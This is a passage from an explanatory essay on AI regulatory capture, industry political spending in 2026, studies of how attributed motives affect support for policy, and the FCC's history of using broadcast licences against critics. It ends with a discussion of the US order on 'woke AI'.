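Companies on both sides then put money into the congressional and state elections of 2026. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were the main early backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. The committee said it raised $125 million in 2025. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as a third founder, but Meta put tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. On the other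 side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards and is led by two former members of Congress, one from each party.

Both networks set up separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans, so neither was partisan in the usual sense. a16z presented its political program as a defense of entrepreneurs against advocacy groups whose work, it said, protected established companies. Yet the president of OpenAI, one of the most established AI companies, was a major donor on the same side as a16z.

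Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law and was running for Congress. An affiliate ran advertisements about his former job at Palantir, a data company, and Palantir's work for the immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, one of the network's donors, co-founded Palantir. The donors were open about their interest in AI rules, but a voter who saw only the advertisements would have thought the dispute was about immigration.

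### What researchers have found

Experts who study AI policy worry more about capture making rules too weak, although public argument about capture has concentrated on rules that are too strict. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of these experts, from government, universities and advocacy groups, in January and February 2024. None worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy, asked which mattered in AI, and coded the transcripts.

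Most of the experts feared that industry influence would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most did not think AI companies had captured American policy, though many were uneasy about their influence. Experts in fifteen of the interviews named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, for example when companies tell officials that regulation would hand victory to China. Experts in thirteen named direct advocacy.

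The study interviewed only seventeen people, some of them recruited through the researchers' contacts, so it can't show how common any of this is. Interviewees from advocacy groups may also be quicker to notice lobbying against rules than lobbying for them, and the interviews took place before the fight over SB 1047. But the study fits OpenAI's behavior in that fight better than Andreessen's theory does. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that favor regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

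In 2026, Birhane and colleagues drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, applied it to 100 news articles and found 249 instances, most often attempts to shape public debate or to evade existing laws. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends heavily on their definition of capture, which includes a company's contested reading of copyright law. They say the study doesn't measure how much capture occurs.

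*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. After adjustment for comment length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. These findings fit poorly with the theory that companies capture agencies by flooding them with technical material, and the paper concludes that comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators. Private meetings leave no such record, and companies with direct access to the White House may see less need to cite evidence in public comments.

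### When the proposer's interest matters

Judging a rule by who would profit from it works especially badly for AI, partly because most opponents would profit from having no rules and partly because the proposals would burden very different groups.

Suppose complying with a rule costs $1 million a year. That is under 1 percent of the cost of a $140 million training run, but 20 percent for a start-up spending $5 million. Without a threshold, such a rule would be an effective barrier to entry. With the threshold of 10^26 operations, the start-up pays nothing. This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. If the price halves every two years, a $140 million run costs $35 million after four, so a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. A revenue test like the one in SB 53 largely fixes this problem.

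A license would burden a newcomer more than a reporting rule would, because the company has to pay its engineers while it waits for a decision. Unlike the airline board, Biden's order and the California bills did not let competitors object to a newcomer, and Altman did not ask for that. The airline record gives reason to worry that a licensing agency would eventually have let them do so. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that such an agency would face pressure from groups other than AI companies, such as lawyers, teachers and doctors, who might press it to keep AI out of their professions.

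The interests of whoever proposes a rule matter most when others cannot check their claims. If a company says its unreleased model is dangerous and nobody else can test it, the public should ask what the company gains from being believed. Lobbyists for lighter rules also seek exemptions that fit one firm. Wei and colleagues describe how Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI law.

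A speaker's interests matter much less when outsiders can check the claim. Anyone can work out whether a $5 million start-up falls under SB 53, for example, and Amodei and Sacks would get the same answer.

A better test is whether companies still support a rule once it exempts small rivals, since a company that wants to shut those rivals out should then lose interest. Altman suggested such an exemption from the start, and Anthropic kept supporting SB 53 with one in it. This counts against the simplest version of the charge, that they wanted to crush start-ups. They may still have wanted milder advantages, such as a reputation for responsibility or rules that fit their existing practices. OpenAI's conduct suggests that it enjoyed the reputation without much wanting the rules.

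Some opponents of licensing have applied their principle consistently. In June 2026, Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, rejected state ownership and central control of AI, whether the idea came from progressives, conservative populists or AI companies, because officials would end up choosing which firms deserve support. That objection holds regardless of who would profit, and it also applies to informal control. In May 2026, as the White House considered reviewing models before release, the blogger thezvi argued in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* that years of hostility to even modest proposals had left the government to improvise. He quoted Neil Chilson, a critic of AI regulation, who warned that arbitrary, informal decisions can be worse than formal rules because they favor companies with connections.

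## Experiments and polls on how suspected motives change support for a rule

Both sides of the argument over AI licensing put much of their effort into telling the public who would profit from a rule. Psychologists and political scientists have found that this kind of information can affect support for a policy more than its content does, though less so when people know more about the policy.

### The party behind a policy

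*Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) reports the best-known experiments. In the first, 79 students with strong political views read an invented newspaper report about a state welfare plan. One version of the plan paid a family with one child almost $800 a month and was more generous than any real American program. The other paid $250 and was harsher than any real one. Half the students read that 95 percent of House Democrats backed the plan, and the rest read the same about House Republicans.

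Liberal students rated a plan 5.46 on average on a scale from 1 to 7 if Democrats backed it and 3.15 if Republicans did. Conservative students gave it 5.49 with Republican backing and 2.69 with Democratic backing. Neither group responded significantly differently to generous and harsh plans. The students denied that the parties had swayed them and attributed their ratings mostly to the details of the plan and their own philosophy of government.

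The students had understood the details of the plans. In a second experiment, 54 liberals read the plans, and those who heard nothing about the parties preferred the generous one, by 4.75 to 3.31. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as closely as the others did. Following a party can be sensible, since a busy person may assume that legislators who share her values have read the bill, but it is harder to defend when she has just read the bill herself.

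Cohen was surprised to find that both liberals and conservatives liked a plan better when it went against the usual leanings of the party behind it. For example, a generous plan backed by Republicans scored 4.94, compared with 3.70 for a harsh plan they backed. This may be because people trust speakers who seem to argue against their own interest. If that holds for regulators, an agency that has delayed a friendly company's AI model will more easily convince the public that it had an honest reason for delaying a hostile company's model.

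Cohen's students were few and strongly partisan, and later work has found voters more responsive to policy information. *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) reported two experiments in which information about a policy affected people's opinions at least as much as their party's position did. In large experiments, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) found that giving people information about a policy weakened the party's influence, but getting them to think harder did not. Party influence also appears outside surveys. *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* (Nemčok, Wass and Vesa) found that Finnish voters' views shifted in response to real welfare reforms that their own parties had started.

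Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. In *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002), Maoz, Ward, the Stanford psychologist Lee Ross and colleagues showed Israeli Jews a real peace plan that Israelis had written. Readers thought less of the plan when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. It is reasonable to suspect that an opponent's terms favor the opponent, but the Palestinians had not written these terms.

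The opponent can also be one's own government. In the second study, Jewish hawks, but not doves, thought that a proposal attributed to Israel's dovish government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. But Hertz (2021) repeated an American experiment by Anthony Fowler and William Howell and also found that partisans move toward the positions of the opposing party's leaders as well as their own party's.

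### What people think the motive is

Those experiments varied who backed a policy and left people to guess why. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked about motives directly. In their first study, 285 Democrats and Republicans rated how much a party was driven by love of its own side and by hatred of the other. People rating their own party scored love higher than hate (4.47 to 3.63), while those rating the opposing party scored hate higher than love (4.56 to 3.53). Surveys of Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern, although the 1,266 Palestinians thought love and hate drove their own side almost equally.

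In the fifth study, 331 partisans rated the opposing party's hate and love, and those promised a payment for accuracy gave less hostile ratings. They put hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, compared with 5.27 and 3.89 in the unpaid group. Some of the hostility in such ratings may therefore be a way of showing support for one's own party. The paid group may also have guessed which answer the researchers would reward.

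The paper uses "bias" to mean a tendency rather than an error, and its ratings do not show which party was more hateful. A Democrat or Republican who thinks a particular regulator from the other party acts out of spite may be right.

People are also less swayed by their own party when they suspect its motives. *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (Robison, 2021) reports three online experiments with about 5,000 American partisans, the first about moving air traffic control from the FAA to a private non-profit agency. Learning that their party supported a proposal raised people's support for it by about 8 percentage points. When the article they read also suggested that lobbyists or donors had bought the party's position, the gain fell to about 4 points.

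In the third experiment, party supporters who read this insinuation still expected the policy to turn out about as well as other supporters did, so they seem to have disliked how the party reached its decision. The insinuation did not work reliably, though. In a fourth experiment, with about 1,000 people, it cut the gain only from 12 points to 10, which could be chance. Suspicion did not wipe out a party's influence in any of these experiments.

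### Naming the source of an AI rule

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight ran a similar test on an AI bill. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), it asked 849 Americans whether they supported a senator's proposal to make AI companies hand half of their stock to a publicly owned fund. It asked another 841 the same question but named the senator as Bernie Sanders, who is well to the left of most of his colleagues. Support was 69 percent without the name and 64 percent with it. Among Republicans it was 59 percent and 48 percent, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

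The overall drop of 5 points is about as large as the margin of error for comparing the two halves of the sample. The Republican drop is only slightly more convincing, because the margin would be roughly 9 points if about 300 Republicans saw each version. The bill was also about who owns AI companies, and Republicans can infer a good deal about such a bill from Sanders's name. A safety test requirement might lose less support with him as its sponsor.

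Verasight asked people what they thought of companies that propose rules for their own industry, though it did not test the effect of naming a company as the source. Only 9 percent said the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43 percent said they mainly benefited the companies "in ways that favor established players and block competition". Another 15 percent saw both motives equally, and a third were unsure. Few respondents can have followed the dispute over Anthropic's motives closely, and the answer that 43 percent chose spelled out the theory of regulatory capture for them. Yet 89 percent of the same respondents wanted independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, an idea that OpenAI's chief executive had proposed to the Senate in 2023.

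A company's name may now be a partisan signal too. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in a poll of corporate reputations, Republicans and Democrats had similarly favorable opinions of AI companies in 2024, but two years later Republicans' opinion had improved and Democrats' had fallen sharply. Axios (2026), which sponsors the poll, quoted the head of its polling partner as saying that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had shifted to the right.

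In polls, people favor scientists over companies to make decisions about AI. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked in a survey who should decide how such systems develop. International scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations took the top three places, and companies came fourth. In Anthropic's own poll, 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology and 43 percent trusted independent experts, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic Survey*. Neither poll named the experts, and people might have less trust in a panel of real individuals with employers and past political donations.

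### Trust in the government when the president changes

How much Americans trust the government to judge AI depends heavily on who is in power. The first four rows below come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), and the last two from Verasight.

| Question | Date | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the U.S. government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
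| Same | February 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Little or no confidence in U.S. companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| Same | February 2026 | 53% | 65% |
| Federal government should be able to block a system "found to pose a risk" | June 2026 | 80% | 83% |
| Government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies | June 2026 | 52% | 53% |

Between Pew's two surveys, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president, and distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Party loyalty must explain some of this. But Trump had also revoked Biden's reporting rule, which gave Democrats who wanted such rules a better reason than loyalty to lose confidence. The parties also moved apart in their views of companies, even though the election had not changed who ran them.

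Republicans and Democrats are about equally concerned about AI but differ in how much they trust the United States to regulate it. In Pew Research Center (2025), 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. Tech Brew (2025) reported from Pew's data that 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively, while 54 percent of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so.

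The last two rows of the table look inconsistent with the first two. Three-quarters of Democrats doubt that the government can regulate AI, yet more than four-fifths would let it block a release. These were different polls, and Verasight seems to have offered no "unsure" answer on blocking, which pushes support up. The wording also matters because the question describes a system already "found to pose a risk" and leaves out the possibility that the test was dishonest or the finding false.

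Democrats and Republicans give very different answers when a poll question names politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Donald Trump has, and 73 percent of Democrats but only 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of any issue in the survey.

During a public dispute between the government and Anthropic over a new model, Verasight asked Americans "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe". Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they did not know enough. Republicans chose the government by 38 percent to 9, and Democrats also leaned toward it. Because the question asked only which of the two people trusted more, the answers are weak evidence of how much they trusted either.

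In other countries, too, wanting rules is separate from trusting the people who make them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Neither ideology nor trust in government predicted how far people agreed "that AI requires regulation". Respondents then chose between pairs of imaginary proposals, none of which gave the government a president or a party. Putting safety ahead of innovation made a proposal about 12 points more likely to be chosen, while putting government rather than companies in charge added only about 3. Brazilians slightly preferred companies.

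People's confidence in their own government varies by country. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), the accounting firm KPMG found that 86 percent of people in China were confident in their government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. Some Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster.

Telling a pollster that you support a rule takes little effort, so these majorities may not turn into votes. The advertisements against Alex Bores were not about AI rules, which suggests his opponents did not expect such rules to decide many votes.

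### Two readers of the same order

Suppose an agency orders a company it dislikes to withdraw an AI model. One reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agency is acting on a grudge, and another thinks the chance is 60 percent. Both agree such an order is twice as likely if there is a grudge. Later the agency publishes the kind of technical finding that both readers think is five times as likely to come from an honest agency.

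To update, each reader converts the probability of a grudge into odds by dividing it by the probability of no grudge. The reader then multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is with a grudge than without one.

| | Trusting reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10%, or odds of 1 to 9 | 60%, or odds of 3 to 2 |
| After the order (odds × 2) | 2 to 9, so 2/11, about 18% | 3 to 1, so 3/4, or 75% |
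| After the finding (odds ÷ 5) | 2 to 45, so 2/47, about 4% | 3 to 5, so 3/8, or 37.5% |

The order alone widens the gap between the readers from 50 points to 57, although they agree on how strong the evidence is and neither makes a mistake. The finding narrows the gap to about 33 points, and the suspicious reader now thinks an honest motive is more likely than a grudge. If the agency keeps the finding secret, the readers stay at 18 and 75 percent, and each can reasonably think the other naive or paranoid. Officials who have read the evidence and know it is good may not see why the public, which has not read it, still doubts them.

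Secrecy can increase suspicion if people expected the agency to publish its evidence. If an honest agency would publish in 80 percent of cases and an agency with a grudge in 40 percent, silence is three times as likely from the second (60 percent against 20). It raises the readers' estimates of the chance that the agency has a grudge from 18 and 75 percent to 40 and 90 percent. If the law requires secrecy in every case, silence is no evidence of motive. An agency may also have a good reason for secrecy, since a report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help someone do it, but the public can't tell whether a secret reason is good.

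The factor of five applies only if the finding is hard to fake. If the suspicious reader believes that a hostile agency could write an equally alarming report about any model, an honest agency is no more likely to report the finding than a hostile one, and he stays at 75 percent. He may have good grounds for this belief, for example if he has watched the same officials go after other critics. Results that outside testers can repeat would give him a reason to change his mind without trusting the agency.

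## Broadcast licences: rewards for friends and threats to critics under both parties

The history of American broadcasting supports the suspicion that officials turn technical rules against their critics. Two stations on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, so the federal government decides who may broadcast on each frequency. Congress gave that job to a special commission in 1927, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), whose members the president appoints, took it over in 1934. The FCC must judge stations by "the public interest, convenience or necessity", a phrase close to the one Congress later gave the airline board.

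A license lasted three years until 1981 and now generally lasts eight. Under the old system, any outsider could apply for a station's license when it came up for renewal. Hazlett and Sosa, economists who oppose government control of content, note in *"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998) that the commission usually sided with the existing owner, but a challenge delayed the renewal and raised the owner's costs.

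Some of the commission's expectations were easy to check. Until 1981, its guidelines called for AM radio stations to spend 8 percent of their airtime on news, talk or public affairs. The public interest was much harder to define. In 1928 regulators renewed the license of the Socialist Party's station in New York but warned it to show regard for other people's opinions. The next year they refused a Chicago union's station more power and longer hours because it served only organized labor. About a decade later, a right-wing New England network that had carried attacks on President Franklin Roosevelt kept its Boston station by promising to stop broadcasting editorials. The public interest standard could justify all of these decisions, and rules on political slant in AI models have the same weakness.

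### The Johnsons' station in Austin

In 1943 Lady Bird Johnson, whose husband Lyndon was a Texas congressman, bought KTBC, a small radio station in Austin, for $17,500. The commission approved the sale, soon let the station broadcast for longer hours on a better frequency, and later let it increase its power.

In 1952 the family's company opened Austin's first television station, KTBC-TV. The city had no other until February 1965, so KTBC could choose from the programs of every network. During those years Johnson was a senator, then vice president, then president. In March 1964 the Wall Street Journal ran a front-page story about the family's broadcasting fortune by Louis Kohlmeier, who later wrote about airlines' contributions to Nixon's campaign.

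Geography mostly explains why Austin had a television monopoly, but not why it went to the Johnsons' company. Signals on the best channels, 2 to 13, carried a long way, so stations on the same channel had to be far apart. Stations in San Antonio, Houston, Waco and San Angelo used nearly all of these channels, leaving one for Austin. The city could also have had stations on higher channels, but those signals traveled badly over hills, and investors stayed away.

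The company did worse in Waco, where its station, on a weak, high-numbered channel, lasted just over two years despite the Johnson name. When the station closed at the end of 1955, a competitor on channel 10 took over its assets and CBS programs, and the Johnsons' company acquired 29 percent of the competitor.

The evidence of favoritism in Austin is circumstantial. The commission did make the radio license much more valuable, and federal agencies like to please members of Congress. Proving favoritism would take a statement from a commissioner, or a comparison with other small stations that asked for the same changes at about the same time. If those stations waited for years or got nothing, the suspicion would be much stronger. A favor like this could easily leave no record, since the commissioners knew whose wife was applying and nobody had to ask them for anything. In 1972, with Johnson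 out of office, a new FCC rule made the family choose between KTBC-TV and a stake in a cable company, and they sold the station, which is consistent with either earlier favoritism or none.

### Complaints against right-wing radio

In 1949 the commission adopted the Fairness Doctrine, which required stations to cover controversial issues and give opposing views a reasonable opportunity to reply. By the 1960s a station had to provide reply time free if nobody would pay for it, and anyone personally attacked on a program could claim it. The commission enforced the doctrine by asking stations to answer complaints, so the people who complained strongly influenced which stations it affected.

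Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described how Democrats used this in *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1975). According to Hazlett and Sosa, who draw on Friendly's book, a committee that the Democrats set up and funded demanded free time whenever a station carried a conservative host's attack on President John F. Kennedy's nuclear test-ban treaty. After the Senate ratified the treaty, the party used the same method against supporters of Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate. It paid people to monitor right-wing radio and handed out kits on how to demand airtime. The campaign sent 1,035 letters to stations and won 1,678 hours of free time.

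Bill Ruder, an assistant secretary of commerce under Kennedy, later said the strategy had been "to challenge and harass right-wing broadcasters" until they found it too expensive to continue. A lawyer who had worked for the FCC told the party in a confidential report that many small stations would start dropping the programs if the letters kept coming.

One complaint reached the Supreme Court. In November 1964 WGCB, a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a 15-minute program in which the evangelist Billy James Hargis spent two minutes attacking Fred Cook, the author of a critical book on Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply. The station's owner offered to sell him time at the rate Hargis had paid, $7.50 for 15 minutes. A free reply would therefore have cost the station $7.50 in revenue, probably less than the price of a lawyer's letter.

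The commission ordered the station to give Cook the time, and in 1969 the Court upheld the order by eight votes to none. The justices thought that the doctrine increased the range of opinion on the air. If experience showed that it reduced coverage instead, they wrote, "there will be time enough to reconsider the constitutional implications". They apparently didn't know that the Democratic National Committee had hired Cook to write about the political right, ordered 50,000 copies of his book in advance to make sure it was published, told him about the broadcast and helped him complain.

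The party's political motive is well documented, because people who took part in the campaign described it themselves, but their statements do not show that the commissioners shared it. Hargis had attacked Cook by name, and a conservative attacked by a liberal program could have claimed the same right to reply. Each ruling could therefore be neutral while the doctrine as a whole burdened one side more, because that side's opponents had organized and were filing complaints in bulk.

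The commission did take away one licence partly on fairness grounds, that of WXUR, a station controlled by the fundamentalist preacher Carl McIntire. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1972, but not on the basis of the Fairness Doctrine. The commission had also found that the station misled it about its plans when applying for renewal in 1966.

### Nixon and the Washington Post

Republicans used the same methods when they won the White House. In early 1970 aides to President Richard Nixon began planning to have outside groups monitor the media and challenge the licenses of unfriendly broadcasters. When CBS gave the Democrats time to answer Nixon's speeches on Vietnam, the Republican National Committee demanded time to answer the Democrats. The commission ruled in the committee's favor, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. Nixon aide Charles Colson regularly telephoned the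 heads of the networks, and in 1972 he told the president of CBS that the administration was considering a campaign to disrupt the renewal of television licenses.

The Nixon Presidential Library's *Transcript of a Recording of a Meeting Among the President, H.R. Haldeman* covers a conversation on 15 September 1972, the day of the first Watergate indictments, in which Nixon discussed the Washington Post with Haldeman, his chief of staff, and the White House lawyer John Dean. The Post was leading the reporting on Watergate, the burglary at the Democrats' headquarters and the White House's attempts to cover it up. A newspaper needs no licence, but the Post's owner also had television stations in Miami, Jacksonville and Washington. Nixon said the Post would have "damnable, damnable problems" because it had a television station and would have to get the licence renewed. When Dean remarked that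 outsiders were now filing more rival applications, Nixon replied, "And it's going to be God damn active here."

Nixon had to ask when the renewals were due, and Dean didn't know, so they were evidently not discussing a finished plan. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *Tape 359, Conversation 15* includes a log of another recording, which lists the renewal of the Post's Washington radio station near the name of the Post's publisher, Katharine Graham, and a conversation with Colson. The log gives only topics, so it shows that the subject was still on Nixon's mind but not what he wanted done.

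Nixon's allies challenged the Post's Florida licenses. Hazlett and Sosa list one challenge in Jacksonville in 1970, by a man who later became finance chairman of Nixon's Florida campaign, and two in Miami, in 1970 and 1972. Nixon supporters contested the Jacksonville license again in 1973. Poynter's *A Rememberance of Courage* adds that the challengers had close ties to Nixon and his vice president, Spiro Agnew, and that no other Florida stations were challenged, although most were not as well run. The Post kept all its licenses.

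The tape shows that Nixon wanted to use license renewals to punish the Post, but not that he caused the challenges. The 1970 challenges came two years before the conversation, though they fit the plan his aides were drawing up at the time. The timing of the later challenges and the challengers' ties to Nixon make White House involvement likely. But the president's friends could have acted on their own, either to punish the Post or to acquire a television station.

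### What stations gave up to avoid trouble

A threat can change what a station broadcasts even if the official never carries it out. Suppose a station is worth $50 million and its owner thinks a program criticizing the official adds a 1-in-200 chance of losing the license. The expected loss is $250,000. If the program earns $100,000 before the next renewal, dropping it makes business sense, even though the owner would almost certainly keep the license. Legal fees are a further reason to drop it, because the owner pays them even if the station wins.

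Most of the stations that had carried Hargis dropped him. More than a decade after the Red Lion broadcast, he said that many were still afraid of his program. The tactic also worked in disputes that did not involve presidents. When the beverage industry prepared advertisements against a California ballot measure on recycling bottles, the measure's supporters wired 500 stations and demanded that any station running the advertisements give supporters twice as much airtime for free. Two-thirds of the stations refused the advertisements.

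Large networks gave way too. In mid-1973, after CBS chairman William Paley met Nixon's chief of staff at the White House, the network announced that it would stop analyzing presidential speeches immediately after they ended. It also pulled a radio commentary in which one of its correspondents criticized the decision. Paley denied that anyone had pressured him and said he wanted fairer coverage. CBS resumed the analysis only after a memo about the meeting leaked, some four and a half months later. The leak makes his denial less convincing, though he may have sincerely come to believe that the cautious choice was also the fair one.

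The CBS reporter Daniel Schorr told a Senate hearing in 1972 that the government could rarely scare reporters directly, and that "it is our employers who feel the real pressure". Dan Rather, later the network's anchorman, recalled that when he moved from newspaper work to a radio station early in his career, he found his new colleagues discussing how the FCC might react to a story. The FCC relied heavily on such testimony in 1985 when it concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged controversial programs. But broadcasters also had a commercial reason to describe the doctrine as harmful, because it took up their airtime.

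If a station gives in before the regulator rules, there is no official decision to check against the five questions, and no court can overturn a program change that the owner calls editorial judgement.

### Talk radio after 1987

The commission abolished the Fairness Doctrine in August 1987, so researchers could look for a chilling effect by examining what stations did next. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, used industry data on stations' formats and found a clear break in the trend at about that time. According to their 1998 article, news, talk and public affairs rose from 4.29 percent of AM formats in 1975 to 27.60 percent in 1995, with 20.89 points of the increase coming after 1987. That is a rise of about 0.2 points a year before the doctrine ended and about 2.6 points a year afterwards.

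The timing is suggestive, and the 1981 repeal of other rules on radio programming had little effect on these formats. But AM stations had another reason to change. FM has better sound, and by 1979 it had overtaken AM in listeners. The number of FM stations doubled between 1975 and 1995, while the number of AM stations grew by only 11 percent. AM stations that were losing their music audience needed something else to broadcast, and speech sounds fine on AM. Music fell from about 91 percent of AM formats to 52 percent.

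FM offers a rough comparison, since the doctrine applied there too. News and talk rose only from 4.64 to 7.39 percent of FM formats over the twenty years. If fear of complaints had been the main obstacle to talk, one might expect a larger increase on FM. Hazlett and Sosa reply that repeal let AM stations use an advantage they already had, which would explain why FM changed less. Their explanation also accounts for the timing, which competition from FM alone does not, because FM had been ahead for eight years before AM talk took off. National syndication may also have mattered. Rush Limbaugh, the conservative host who became the genre's biggest star, went national in 1988, though stations might have been more reluctant to carry him if they had owed his targets free airtime to reply.

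The format data also can't show whether listeners heard a wider range of views. A station that swapped country music for one-sided talk counts as an increase in information, but the doctrine's supporters wanted each station to present more than one side. The figures make it likely that the doctrine discouraged some talk radio, but they don't show how much, or whether the cause was political misuse of the doctrine or the ordinary cost of giving away airtime.

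### ABC's licenses in 2025 and 2026

The commission has recently gone further than Nixon's allies did, using its own powers against stations whose network the president had attacked. President Donald Trump chose Brendan Carr as chairman for his second term. In March 2025 the commission opened an investigation into diversity policies at Disney, which owns the ABC network. That September, after the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel made remarks about Trump and his supporters, Carr said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," according to Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr's War On ABC* (2026). On 28 April 2026, a day after Trump attacked another of Kimmel's sketches, the commission ordered all eight of ABC's own stations to apply for renewal within 30 days, although none of their licences was due to expire before 2028.

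TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) reports that the commission relied on a rule letting it call in a license early if it considers this "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". It was investigating whether Disney had illegally discriminated by race or sex, and Carr also said that Disney's answers had been deficient. The justification has some basis, since the rule exists and the investigation began more than a year before the sketch. ABC's stations replied that the investigation was a pretext and that the commission had not demanded early renewal in over five decades. By then the commission had also opened a diversity investigation of Comcast, which owns NBC, without calling in the licenses of NBC's stations. Advanced Television's *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent* (2026) reports that the National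 Association of Broadcasters, which also represents ABC's competitors, called the order "unprecedented".

On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan, a federal district judge in Washington, blocked the review and found that Disney was likely to prove retaliation. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) describes the evidence. The judge counted eleven times in two years when Trump had called for ABC to lose its licenses over its editorial decisions. Only 17 days after announcing the review, the commission told Disney that it was dissatisfied with the company's answers. At a hearing in October, the government's lawyer first said he was not sure how else the commission could have got the information, then conceded that it could have issued a subpoena or fined the company. That concession seriously weakens the government's case under the *Mt. Healthy*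 test, which requires it to show that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The evidence of a political motive is stronger here than in any of the earlier episodes, because the officials spoke in public and the agency itself took the unusual step. But the ruling is a preliminary finding about what Disney will probably prove at trial, and the commission disputes it on both the facts and the law.

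ABC had already changed its programs while it waited. Its daytime talk show *The View* has had no political candidates as guests since February 2026, when the commission began asking whether the show owed their opponents equal time. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, went on YouTube instead of television. Talarico still won, but Texans with little interest in politics were less likely to come across the interview. According to Laughing Place's *Judge Blocks FCC's Early Review of ABC Station Licenses*, the judge declined to forbid the commission from using other threats to influence ABC's editorial decisions, and the commission's other investigations can continue.

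## Judging what AI models say about politics: American neutrality rules and China's pre-release review

China and the United States both judge AI models by the political content of their answers. China reviews chatbots before companies may offer them to the public. In 2025 the U.S. government set political conditions for the models it buys, and in 2026 one of its agencies proposed treating hidden bias in any commercial model as deceiving the customer. Officials in both countries are vetting whose interests and views a model advances, and both have tried to make that something they can determine from documents or test scores.

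### The "woke AI" order

President Trump signed the American order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires federal agencies to buy only large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and scientific inquiry first, and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

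The order binds agencies, so a developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. It also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate private models. The government's case is the same as any buyer's. Taxpayers of every party pay for the software that drafts an agency's letters or answers citizens' questions, and the agency may refuse a tool that inserts one party's views into them. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) complains of ideology "at the cost of accuracy", and the order gives an example that is a mistake whatever one thinks of diversity. When asked for pictures of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, one major model changed their race or sex.

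But all three of the order's examples are failures that offend conservatives, and DEI is the only ideology it names. Its definition of DEI includes "the suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which a tester can check against the facts. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" like unconscious bias and systemic racism. Scholars dispute these concepts, and a hostile reader could say that a model incorporates them even if it only explains them accurately. Brookings, a Washington research group, asked what freedom from such dogmas would mean in practice, since it surely could not mean that algorithms must favor discrimination. Trump's own words made the order look less neutral. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him as saying that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models".

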